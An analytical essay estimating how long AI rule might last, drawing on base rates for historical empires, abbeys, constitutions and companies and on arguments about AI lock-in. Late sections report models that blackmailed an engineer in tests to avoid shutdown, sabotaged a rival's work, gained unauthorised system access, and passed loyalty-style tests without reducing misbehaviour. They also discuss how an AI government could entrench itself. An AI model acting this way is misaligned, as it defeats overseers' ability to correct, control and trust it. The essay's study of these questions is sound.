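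It is harder to tell whether any of these bodies survived because they stopped ruling. Two Swiss abbeys suggest that giving up power can help. The abbot of Engelberg gave up his rule over the surrounding valley in 1798, and the abbey is still open. St. Gall, which had governed a much larger territory, closed in 1805. Rost and colleagues attribute the closure to a lack of adaptability, because the abbey insisted on keeping its exceptional constitutional position. A monastery with no claim to power is less of a threat to a new government, although St. Gall's greater wealth and size would have made it a target anyway.

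Governing territory may have saved two of the military orders from the suppression that ended the Templars. After the crusaders lost their last major stronghold in the Holy Land in 1291, the Knights of St John conquered Rhodes, and the Teutonic Order moved its headquarters to Prussia. The Templars had no state of their own, and most of their wealth lay within reach of the kings of western Europe.

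The survivors more clearly shared a source of support that whoever defeated them could not reach. The Knights of St John had estates and members across Europe, the Nizaris had followers outside Persia, and the Jesuits had refuge in Russia. Münster's Anabaptists had no such refuge inside the besieged city, and nearly all the Taiping were in territory the Chinese government reconquered. This explanation comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

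The papacy had more outside support than any of them. When Italy took Rome in 1870, most Catholics lived in other countries, and their donations helped replace the income from the lost provinces. Pius IX did not want to give up power and refused Italy's terms, and his successors did not settle with the Italian state until 1929. Meanwhile, the papacy grew stronger within the Church. Catholic governments had long chosen many of the bishops, but the 1917 code of canon law made it a general rule that the pope appoints them.

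The papacy is a much weaker precedent for rule than its age suggests. The office is nearly two thousand years old by the Church's reckoning, but the popes ruled central Italy for at most 1,114 of those years, and that count includes periods when they had little or no power there. From 932 to 954 a Roman nobleman, Alberic, controlled the city and chose the popes, and his son became pope soon afterwards. For most of the fourteenth century the popes lived in Avignon and lost control of much of their state. French armies removed them from power twice between 1798 and 1814, and a revolution did so again in 1849. Foreign troops restored them after the revolution and protected their rule, with one short break, until 1870, when France withdrew its garrison and Italy took Rome within weeks.

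## Turning historical lifespans into a base rate for AI rule

Annual failure rates for institutions range from about 7% for the reigns of Chinese emperors to 0.18% for Benedictine abbeys. No country has yet lived under persistent AI rule, so anyone forecasting how long it would last has to use the rate for something else, and the forecast will depend mostly on what they choose.

### The reference class problem

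Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that an event belongs to many classes at once, and that its probability can change depending on which class is used. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. The death rates for 60-year-old women, smokers and marathon runners all differ, and the insurer probably has too few records of 60-year-old marathon runners who smoke to calculate their death rate.

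Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects even people who define probability as, for example, a degree of belief, if they want their probabilities to guide what they do. Many philosophers had thought it affected only frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Part of Hájek's answer is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, AI rule has one chance of lasting a century given that it is a kind of empire and another given that it is a kind of company. But he concedes that this does not tell anyone which chance to act on.

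*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The first AI government would be an individual case. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but the narrowest class here, AI governments, is empty.

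### Empire, ruler, company, constitution or church

An AI government would have to collect taxes, keep order and deal with hostile neighbours, as empires did. A single system that held office indefinitely would also resemble a individual ruler, and the main threat to it might come from the people closest to it, as it has for many dictators. Like a company, it would have no natural lifespan, and its creators might own it or sell it. Like a church, it would have to apply old principles to circumstances its founders never imagined.

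The comparison with constitutions is less obvious, but an AI ruler would probably work from written instructions that other people might want to change. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) traces most decisions to replace a constitution to an ambitious head of government. In their theory, wars and other crises tempt the leader to go beyond the constitution's limits. A leader who expects others to enforce those limits may hold back, and one who can easily amend the constitution has less reason to replace it.

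The best reference class depends on what people want to last. Constitutions and regimes often end at different times, and Elkins and colleagues found that only about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844 while its government stayed authoritarian, and Colombia went through several changes of regime under one constitution. The rate for constitutions is therefore more useful for estimating whether an AI government's instructions would stay the same, and the rates for empires and other governing bodies are more useful for estimating whether that government would still rule.

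A new constitution usually keeps some of the content of the one it replaces. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and its predecessor, compared with 0.98 between the same constitution before and after a year of amendments. An AI government could stay in power while its instructions changed as much as a constitution typically does when it is replaced, but the people who approved the original instructions might not recognise that government.

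Chartered companies that governed colonies may be the closest precedent for whether an AI government would stay in power. The main threat to their rule was usually the government that had granted their powers. An AI government that people set up deliberately would be in a similar position as long as they could still take its powers back. If nobody could, empires would be a better comparison. Both choices are debatable, so it helps to check how much the base rate changes with the reference class.

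### The rates in one table

The 41 empires on Arbesman's list lasted 220 years on average. If the risk of ending is the same at every age, that means a yearly risk of 1/220, or 0.45%, and the chance of lasting t years is e^(−t/220). That chance is 96% for 10 years, 63% for 100 years and about 1% for 1,000 years. The table applies the same method to the other classes.

| Class | Yearly risk of ending | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Are short-lived cases missing? |
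|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic regimes, 1946–2010 | 7.1% | 49% | 0.1% | Almost 0 | Few |
| Reigns of Chinese emperors | 6.9% | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0 | Few |
| Dictators who do not age, in Sandberg's model | 6.3% | 54% | 0.2% | Almost 0 | Unclear |
| Listed North American companies | 5.8% | 56% | 0.3% | Almost 0 | Yes, since many weak firms fail before listing |
| National constitutions | 3.6% | 69% | 3% | Almost 0 | Few |
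| Chinese dynasties | 1.0% | 90% | 36% | 0.003% | Some, including the Qin |
| Chartered companies that governed | 0.9% | 91% | 39% | 0.01% | Yes, since most of the ten are famous |
| Arbesman's 41 empires | 0.45% | 96% | 63% | 1% | Yes |
| German territories | 0.40% | 96% | 67% | 2% | Some, mainly tiny lordships |
| Religious bodies that governed | 0.40% | 96% | 67% | 2% | Yes, since the list is incomplete |
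| Ciliberti's 168 empires | 0.34% | 97% | 71% | 3% | Yes |
| Self-governing cities | 0.29% | 97% | 75% | 5% | Yes, since small cities are left out |
| Benedictine abbeys | 0.18% | 98% | 84% | 17% | Yes, since some may have failed before becoming independent |

Where short-lived cases are missing, true lifespans are probably shorter than the recorded ones. This affects every class with at least a 1% chance of reaching 1,000 years, and the thousand-year figures are the most sensitive to it. In the invented example based on Wand's model, missing records raised the apparent mean lifespan of states from 200 years to 267. That raises the estimated chance of lasting a century from 61% to 69%, but more than triples the estimated chance of lasting a millennium, from 0.7% to 2.4%.

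The thousand-year figures for the classes near the top of the table may instead be too low, as they would be for any group that mixes fragile and robust members. Daepp and colleagues suspected that more listed companies reach a great age than a constant risk would predict, because their curve fitted the data only when they accounted for companies that were still operating when the data ended.

The figure for constitutions is also uncertain. It comes from the 19-year half-life in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. But *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins's blog post previewing the book, puts the yearly risk of ending at 2.7% at its peak, at age 15, and about 2% at age 50. Even at the peak rate, it would take about 25 years for half of all constitutions to end, so the half-life and the yearly risks must come from different calculations. At a steady 2% a year, 13% of constitutions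 would reach 100 years, instead of 3%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster might try to avoid choosing a class at all by using the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something has happened S times in T trials, the rule gives the chance that it will happen on the next trial as

(S + 1)/(T + 2)

If there have been no trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a new AI government a 50% chance of ending in its first period, whatever the length of that period. Its chance of surviving n periods is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which comes to 1/(n + 1). Its chance of lasting 100 years is therefore 50% if the periods are centuries, 9% if they are decades, 1% if they are years, and 0.003% if they are days.

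Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022) illustrates the same flaw with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3, or 67%. If it counts as ten one-year trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. The answers differ because each choice of unit implies a different starting assumption about how common earthquakes are.

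Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the unit of time by treating time as continuous. For an event that has not yet happened, their formula is the same as Gott's rule. But it needs some period of observation, so it gives no usable answer for a government that has not begun. They also warn against relying on it when the observation period is short and there may be other reasons to expect a long wait.

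The underlying problem, according to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that the rule ignores everything people already know at the start. In 2003 it would have given the Gherkin, a newly finished office tower in London, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. The post accepts the rule for Christianity, because the main reason to expect it to last is that it has already lasted 2,000 years, but a new government has no such record.

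The post recommends estimating the first-year risk from reference classes. If that risk is 1/M, the risk after N years of survival is about 1/(N + M). The printed formula adds 2 to the denominator, which makes little difference when M is large. If the starting date is uncertain, the post suggests averaging the results from several plausible dates. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the same approach to forecast when advanced AI will arrive, and calls the result a "semi-informative prior".

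The rule therefore needs a reference class to give a sensible answer, but it treats the risk taken from that class as a guess and lowers it after every year of survival. If the government's risk starts at 1% a year, close to the rate for chartered companies, and stays there, it has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. Under the revised rule, the chances are 50% and 9%. A forecaster who is more confident in the 1% should lower it more slowly.

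### Averaging over classes

A forecaster who cannot decide between classes can average them. With equal weight on Ciliberti's empires, dictators who do not age, listed companies, constitutions and religious bodies that governed, the average chance of lasting is 74% for 10 years, 28% for 100 years and about 1% for 1,000.

A forecaster should average the five classes' chances of lasting a century, which gives 28%, rather than their yearly risks. The average yearly risk is 3.3%, which would give only a 4% chance of lasting a century, but that calculation assumes the forecaster knows the risk to be 3.3% when they think it may be very high or very low. Nearly all of the 28% comes from the empires and the religious bodies, so the result depends mainly on the weight given to those two classes. Equal weights have no special justification, and someone who thinks AI rule is hardly like a company should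 give companies less weight.

### The typical case and the longest-lasting case

Someone who recommends AI rule because it would be reliably stable is making a claim about the typical AI government. If "reliably" means a 95% chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk of ending can be no more than about 0.05%. The lowest risk in the table, for abbeys, is more than three times that, and the risk for Ciliberti's empires is over six times that. An advocate would have to show that AI would remove most of the causes that ended past governments.

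Someone who fears permanent tyranny has a different concern, because a single lasting case would be enough. Suppose people make 20 attempts at persistent AI rule, each with a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one lasts 1,000 years is 63%. The typical attempt still fails long before then, so the same failure rates can be far too high for the advocate's purposes yet leave a serious risk of lasting tyranny. Venice is a good precedent for warning of that risk, because it shows that a small group can sometimes keep power over a much larger population for centuries.

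Missing cases also matter less to someone worried about tyranny. If the records omit half of all attempts, the true chance of success is 0.5% rather than 1%, but there were also twice as many attempts. Forty attempts at 0.5% each still give an 18% chance of at least one success. This holds only if the forecaster also counts future attempts that collapse within weeks. Applying the 1% rate from incomplete records to all future attempts would overstate the danger.

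### What shared causes change

The 18% figure applies if the 20 attempts are independent. In the table below, each attempt still has a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but the attempts are related in different ways.

| How the attempts are related | Chance that at least one lasts |
|---|---|
| Only one can last, because it destroys or absorbs the others | 20% |
| They are independent | 18% |
| There is a 50% chance of a disaster that ends them all; otherwise each has a 2% chance | 17% |
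| There is a 10% chance that conditions suit AI rule, in which case each has a 10% chance; otherwise none lasts | 9% |
| They all last or all fail | 1% |

Shared causes reduce the chance that at least one attempt lasts, but they make it more likely that several last if one does. Even a 50% chance of a disaster that ends every attempt makes little difference to the chance that at least one lasts, because nearly all of them would have failed anyway. That chance falls much further if the attempts depend on the same favourable conditions.

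Institutions often fail together, as many abbeys and German territories did in the early nineteenth century. AI governments that ran on similar software might share a flaw, or a strength that makes them hard to remove.

Uncertainty about the reference class has a similar effect. If all 20 attempts belong to the same class, but the forecaster does not know which of the five averaged above it is, the chance that at least one lasts 1,000 years is about 16%. Treating the attempts as independent would give 19%.

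In all these calculations, the chance for each attempt stays at about 1%. A new technique that made every AI government harder to overthrow would raise that chance, and the danger could then be much greater than 18%.

### Fewer rivals and more connections

Most of the states used to calculate these rates had armed neighbours, which a world government would not have. Even an ordinary state today is less likely to face conquest than a medieval one. Whether the historical rates still apply depends partly on what ended past states, and researchers disagree about that.

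Ciliberti thinks large empires usually collapsed because of rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. Competition might also explain why empires did not become safer with age, since their rivals kept adapting too. If he is right, a government without rivals could be much safer than past empires, and might become safer still over time. But he inferred this from how the average size of empires changed and did not examine what ended each empire.

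Roman and colleagues instead attribute decline to an administrative burden that grows exponentially, which they call the "chronophage", or time-eater. A world government would face it too. As evidence, they cite spending by China's Qing dynasty, which grew by about 2% a year over long periods, close to the rate in their model. But much of that money went on suppressing rebellions, so the growth in spending may have been a response to decline as well as a cause. Their curve also fits Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan and the Italian Empire, all of which lost their conquests in wars against foreign powers, so a good fit cannot show that decline came from within.

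If conquest ended 70% of Ciliberti's empires, the same share as in the simulation described earlier, removing conquest would, by a rough calculation, cut an empire's yearly risk of ending from 0.34% to 0.10% and raise its chance of lasting 1,000 years from 3% to 37%.

That calculation assumes that removing one cause leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful. Neighbours often conquered weak states that would soon have collapsed anyway, so without conquest more states would collapse from within. But raids and wars also weakened many states that later fell to internal revolts, so without external attacks there might be fewer internal collapses. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

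Connections between states create a danger that older records may understate. Kemp and his colleagues, quoted in Resilience, warn that instability in a superpower such as the United States could set off a "domino effect across borders", and say that the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 showed how connections can amplify a shock. Marten Scheffer, who led the study of ageing states, says in a University of Exeter announcement that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones. The announcement adds that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves. An AI government that survived by reinventing itself might rule for 1,000 years without locking in its founders' aims.

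A world government would also allow fewer separate attempts at lasting rule, but that would not necessarily make lasting tyranny less likely. If removing outside rivals raised a regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years to 37%, a 1,000-year tyranny would be more likely with one tyrannical world government than with 20 separate tyrannies that each had a 1% chance.

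## Whether AI would remove the causes that ended past regimes

The historical rates are a guide to AI rule only if what ended earlier governments could also end an AI government. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think people could use AGI to build an institution that faithfully pursued a chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

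### Four causes of past instability

Finnveden and colleagues name four reasons why governments have been unstable, but don't claim the list is complete. The last column of the table gives the condition each remedy depends on.

| Cause | Example | How AI could remove it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish conquistadors and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no foreign enemies | Somebody has formed a world government |
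| Ageing and death | A dictator dies and the successor has different views | Software does not age, and spare copies survive accidents and assassinations | The copies keep the same goals |
| New technology and values | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | No new invention would let a weak group overpower a dominant government, and inventions would eventually run out | The government is already dominant |
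| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or stand aside while others do | AI systems replace the soldiers, police and officials | The AI systems are loyal |

The last row probably matters most for individual rulers, because members of the ruling elite have been the main danger to modern dictators, and a ruler who relied only on loyal software would not need an elite. Ending ageing would help rulers much less, if Sandberg's estimate of four extra years is about right.

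Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge important limits to their argument. It is about what people could build, and they say little about whether anyone will. It also assumes that somebody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They think a government that wanted only stability would face an easier version of that problem, because it could make do with AI of roughly human ability and test it for as long as it liked. If nobody solves alignment in time, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge, and they do not discuss how stable that would be. Their claim about millions of years applies to an institution with uncontested military and economic power, such as one that most of the world's major powers had agreed to set up.

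### Copies that fail together

A written constitution records only a little of what its founders thought. Nobody can ask the Bible's authors about technologies they never imagined, but an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with a government's founders could answer new questions on their behalf. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar arrangement in which an AI system enforces a constitution through the police and the army, and the government periodically reloads the original AI to check that its successors still have the same goals. He compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, about the American constitution.

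Digital storage could protect such a system from small errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies of every bit and trust the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. The same method can protect calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The extra work grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method stays practical for very long calculations.

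A fire or an earthquake can destroy a whole data centre, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider natural catastrophes a small threat because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, and an AI government could run on nuclear power or stored energy for a few years without sunlight.

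However, copies give much less protection against anything that affects all of them at once. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its ruling system, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and engineers replace lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in 10 billion. If there is also a 0.1% yearly chance that an attacker finds a flaw common to all five, the total risk becomes 0.1% a year, ten million times higher. The chance of lasting 1,000 years then falls to 37%, and adding more identical copies would not improve it.

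Finnveden and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to assume small hardware faults occur independently, but not larger disruptions. When considering attacks on a dominant institution, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A hack might do worldwide damage under a centralised government that it could not do in a more divided world, and none of the historical rates includes this danger.

Identical AI systems would agree even when they were all wrong, so an institution could protect itself by using systems that differ from one another. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a majority vote among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. But the more the systems differ, the more likely they are to disagree about what the founders wanted.

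MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind might come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness. Copies of Stalin could have been as dangerous to one another as Stalin was to his colleagues. This is one reason Finnveden and colleagues prefer newly designed AI systems to copies of people.

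### Applying an old goal to a new world

Error correction can preserve every bit of a stored goal without settling what the goal means. A government has to learn about new events, and that learning may change what its AI systems value. Finnveden and colleagues note that people seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, not in one separate place. If AI systems do the same, new experience could shift their values even without hardware errors.

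They propose several safeguards:

- The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state.
- When a hard case came up, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their conclusions.
- Systems that had learned little since their last reset could supervise those that had learned a lot.
- If some argument still led the systems to disagree, the institution could keep them from hearing it.

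At the extreme, the institution could stop all progress in philosophy and technology so that no unfamiliar case ever arose.

Resetting an AI ruler would restore its earlier state, but the world would have changed in the meantime. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, proposes forced restarts to end an AI dictatorship, because a restarted ruler might return to goals that no longer fit its surroundings. To avoid this, somebody would have to brief the restarted system on everything that had happened since, and whoever wrote the briefing would have hidden power over it, much as the Medici had over Florence's magistrates. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests letting some copies decide how to brief the others, which would make manipulation harder, but those copies would also need a briefing.

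The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a ruler's immortality would keep its values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that people change their values as they live, and that software "consistently rots". The comparison with firms and nations does not fully answer Finnveden and colleagues, because no nation can restore its founders to their original state and ask them to check its laws. The point about software is harder to dismiss, because an old program often stops working properly when the programs and machines around it change, even if its own code stays the same.

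An institution that stopped all change would avoid this problem. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be enough to achieve it. But a government with rivals could not safely stagnate.

### Whether trained values hold today

Today's AI systems show how well developers can instil values in AI and check that they have succeeded, although these systems are not AGI and nobody has built them to preserve a government's aims for centuries. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's AI model Claude. In tests using fictional scenarios, earlier versions of Claude had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown or sabotaged a rival system's work.

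Training the model on thousands of similar situations in which an AI resisted temptation reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times the size that more closely resembled the tests.

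These results are partly encouraging for a government trying to preserve its values. The values carried over to situations quite unlike the training, and improvements from documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, lasted through further training. However, this persistence was shown only to the end of a training run, not over a century.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases resembling their tests improved scores on those tests without reducing misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. A government that trained its systems until they passed every loyalty test could therefore make disloyalty harder to find without removing it. The researchers say they cannot rule out situations in which even their best models would take harmful actions.

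Preserved training examples may not determine a system's values either. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical final training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended character. An institution could avoid this problem by keeping a finished model instead of its training examples, but the problem would return whenever the institution built a new kind of system and tried to give it the old values.

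Finnveden and colleagues hope that supervisors could also check loyalty by examining a system's internal workings. Anthropic has a team working on this, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. It made the change partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that inspect a model's internal activity may make up for this, but a government could not yet rely on them to guarantee loyalty.

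The record outside the laboratory is mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic blamed its own security practices, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. An AI government with those faults in reasoning and behaviour might follow its founders' instructions in ways they would have hated.

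On the other hand, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found training fixes for all ten types of alignment failure it tackled, without making the models less capable. If AI can repair other AI, alignment may become easier as systems improve. But researchers measured the fixes on the same public tests on which Claude was trying to improve the models' scores, so some may be as narrow as the first remedy for blackmail. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

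Another difficulty is how often companies replace their models. In 2025, Claude 4 was Anthropic's leading model family. By December 2026, the company had moved through versions 4.5, 4.6 and 5 to 5.2. An AI government that changed its model only once a year would have 100 successions in a century, compared with roughly 17 for doges and 11 for popes at their median reigns. If each new model had a 1% chance of abandoning the founders' aims, those aims would have a 37% chance of lasting the century.

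Commercial developers replace models to get better ones, and they often change a model's values on purpose. A government that wanted stability could keep the same model indefinitely. This would avoid the risks of succession, but rivals could build more capable systems, so the government would need enough power to stop them.

### Winning dominance and keeping it

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued that this could be the most important century in human history, partly because advanced AI might lead to lock-in. His *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) later called lock-in one of the weakest parts of that case. He thought technology could greatly reduce several causes of change, including death, generational turnover, natural disasters, and governments' inability to monitor their subjects. He was less sure about competition between societies, because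 governments run by digital minds could still attack or threaten one another.

Karnofsky gave three reasons competition might nevertheless end. The first country to develop advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to centuries of progress. The major powers might agree to divide up territory and enforce the agreement. Or defending territory, especially in space, might become so much easier than attacking it that nobody would try. He was "far from confident" in his reasoning.

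If competition continued, the future might be predictable even if no particular ruler stayed in power. Karnofsky suggests that the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings might come to dominate, whoever governed at the start. That would be a kind of lock-in, but it would not support the claim that an AI government could rule for centuries.

Hanson thinks MacAskill's book moves too quickly from immortality to dominance. He writes that immortal beings can compete indefinitely, and gives the example of bacteria, which scientists thought were immortal until recently. He finds only one of the book's routes to dominance remotely adequate, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than everybody else, and he considers it unlikely. He also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition, even to protect moral progress, could itself cause lock-in.

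MacAskill thinks rapid change is much more likely. If AI systems took over AI research, their abilities might grow so fast that a small lead became decisive. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the paper, gives a more than one-in-three chance that such an "intelligence explosion" begins within ten years. He also argues that lock-in could happen without a single world power. Two countries could have their military AI systems enforce a shared treaty, if each could check what the other's systems were programmed to do.

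This disagreement matters because the strongest version of the argument covers only the period after someone has become dominant. A forecast for AI rule also has to include the years before that, when a government could lose a war, run out of money or fall to a coup by the people who still controlled its machines.

Once a government was dominant, keeping power might be much easier. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI system to watch each person all the time. Renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be 7% of 2022 output. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant government would need this much surveillance, since it might only have to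 prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving its territory in space.

MacAskill adds that such a government might not need surveillance. If most of its subjects were AI systems, the government could design them to support it, so there might be no dissidents like those who brought down many earlier regimes.

New technology could also create dangers that earlier governments never faced. A single worldwide system would give attackers one target, and a weapon that could destroy civilisation would threaten even a government with copies everywhere. Finnveden and colleagues reply that any civilisation would have to control such weapons to survive, so the threat is not a special disadvantage of lock-in. That is true, but it still lowers the chance that an AI government lasts.

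### From ten secure years to ten thousand

MacAskill uses the example of a roulette wheel to argue that the constant upheaval of the past need not continue. The ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The example shows that a long period of change can end, but gives no reason to expect this one to end soon. The record of empires gives no reason either, since empires have not become longer-lived over five thousand years. His case therefore has to rest on what new technology can do.

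MacAskill also argues that a government would not need to be permanent from the start. If its leaders were secure for 10 years, they could use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, and those 20 to prepare for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks leaders could reach it before they had the technology for permanent rule, provided that technology arrived in time.

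Whether this works depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 90% chance of getting through each one. Its chance of getting through ten periods, or 10,230 years, is 35%, and the chance keeps falling after that. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, it must make each period safer than the last. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every period, the government has an 81% chance of never falling.

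Empires have done the opposite. At the average risk for empires on Arbesman's list, an empire has a 96% chance of surviving its first 10 years, an 83% chance of surviving the 40 years from age 30, and a 48% chance of surviving the 160 years from age 150. Past rulers also had strong reasons to use their secure years to prepare for later ones. Some dictators became safer after removing their enemies, but only temporarily. An advocate of MacAskill's view can reply that those rulers could not design their successors or soldiers to be loyal.

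Karnofsky gives a related reason to expect lock-in eventually. A society that has avoided it so far might still choose it later, whereas a locked-in society might never change back. Over enough time, even a small yearly chance of lock-in adds up to a large one. But this argument holds only if lock-in is almost impossible to reverse, and many rulers have believed that about regimes that soon collapsed.

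### Combining both views in one forecast

A forecaster does not have to choose between the historical rates and the argument that AI would make them irrelevant. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI government removes every cause of failure except natural catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it is no more durable than the empires on Arbesman's list. The chance that it lasts t years is then

S(t) = 0.1 × e^(−t/1,000,000) + 0.9 × e^(−t/220)

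The one-in-a-million yearly risk comes from Ord's estimate, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. It is only a stand-in for the risk to an AI government, which might survive disasters that people would not.

| Years | Contribution of the secure case | Contribution of the historical case | Chance of lasting |
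|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | 57.1% | 67% |
| 500 | 10.0% | 9.3% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 9.9% | Almost 0 | 10% |

The historical case accounts for most of the chance of survival in the first few centuries because it has most of the weight and a government of that kind often lasts a century or two. By about 480 years, the two cases contribute equally. After 1,000 years, nearly all governments in the historical case have fallen, so almost all the remaining chance comes from the 10% weight on the other case. The forecast gives the government an even chance of lasting at least 180 years or so, but its average lifespan is about 100,000 years because it lasts extremely long in a few possible futures.

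The 10% figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The secure case requires that developers solve alignment, one government or alliance wins dominance, its leaders want to make their rule permanent, and no shared flaw brings the system down. If, for example, each condition has a 56% chance of being met, given that the previous ones have been, the chance of meeting all four is about 10%. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that extremely long stability is possible, but their judgment covers only part of what the secure case requires.

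The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| No chance of the secure case | 63% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 1% chance of the secure case | 64% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% chance of the secure case | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| Historical case uses the rate for chartered companies | 45% | 10% | 10% |
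| Secure case has a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 5% | 0.0005% |

The choice of reference class greatly affects the forecast for the first century but hardly affects the forecast for the first millennium. Longer forecasts depend mostly on how likely the secure case is and whether it is as secure as it sounds. A shared flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the government each year would barely affect the forecast for a century, but it would almost eliminate the chance of lasting 10,000 years.

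People living under an AI government would also learn very slowly which case they were in. If the government lasted a century, the probability of the secure case would rise only from 10% to 15%, because many ordinary empires last that long too. It would take about 480 years to reach 50% and about 1,000 to reach 91%. A useful track record would take centuries to build, so anyone deciding whether to set up such a government would have to judge the technology directly.
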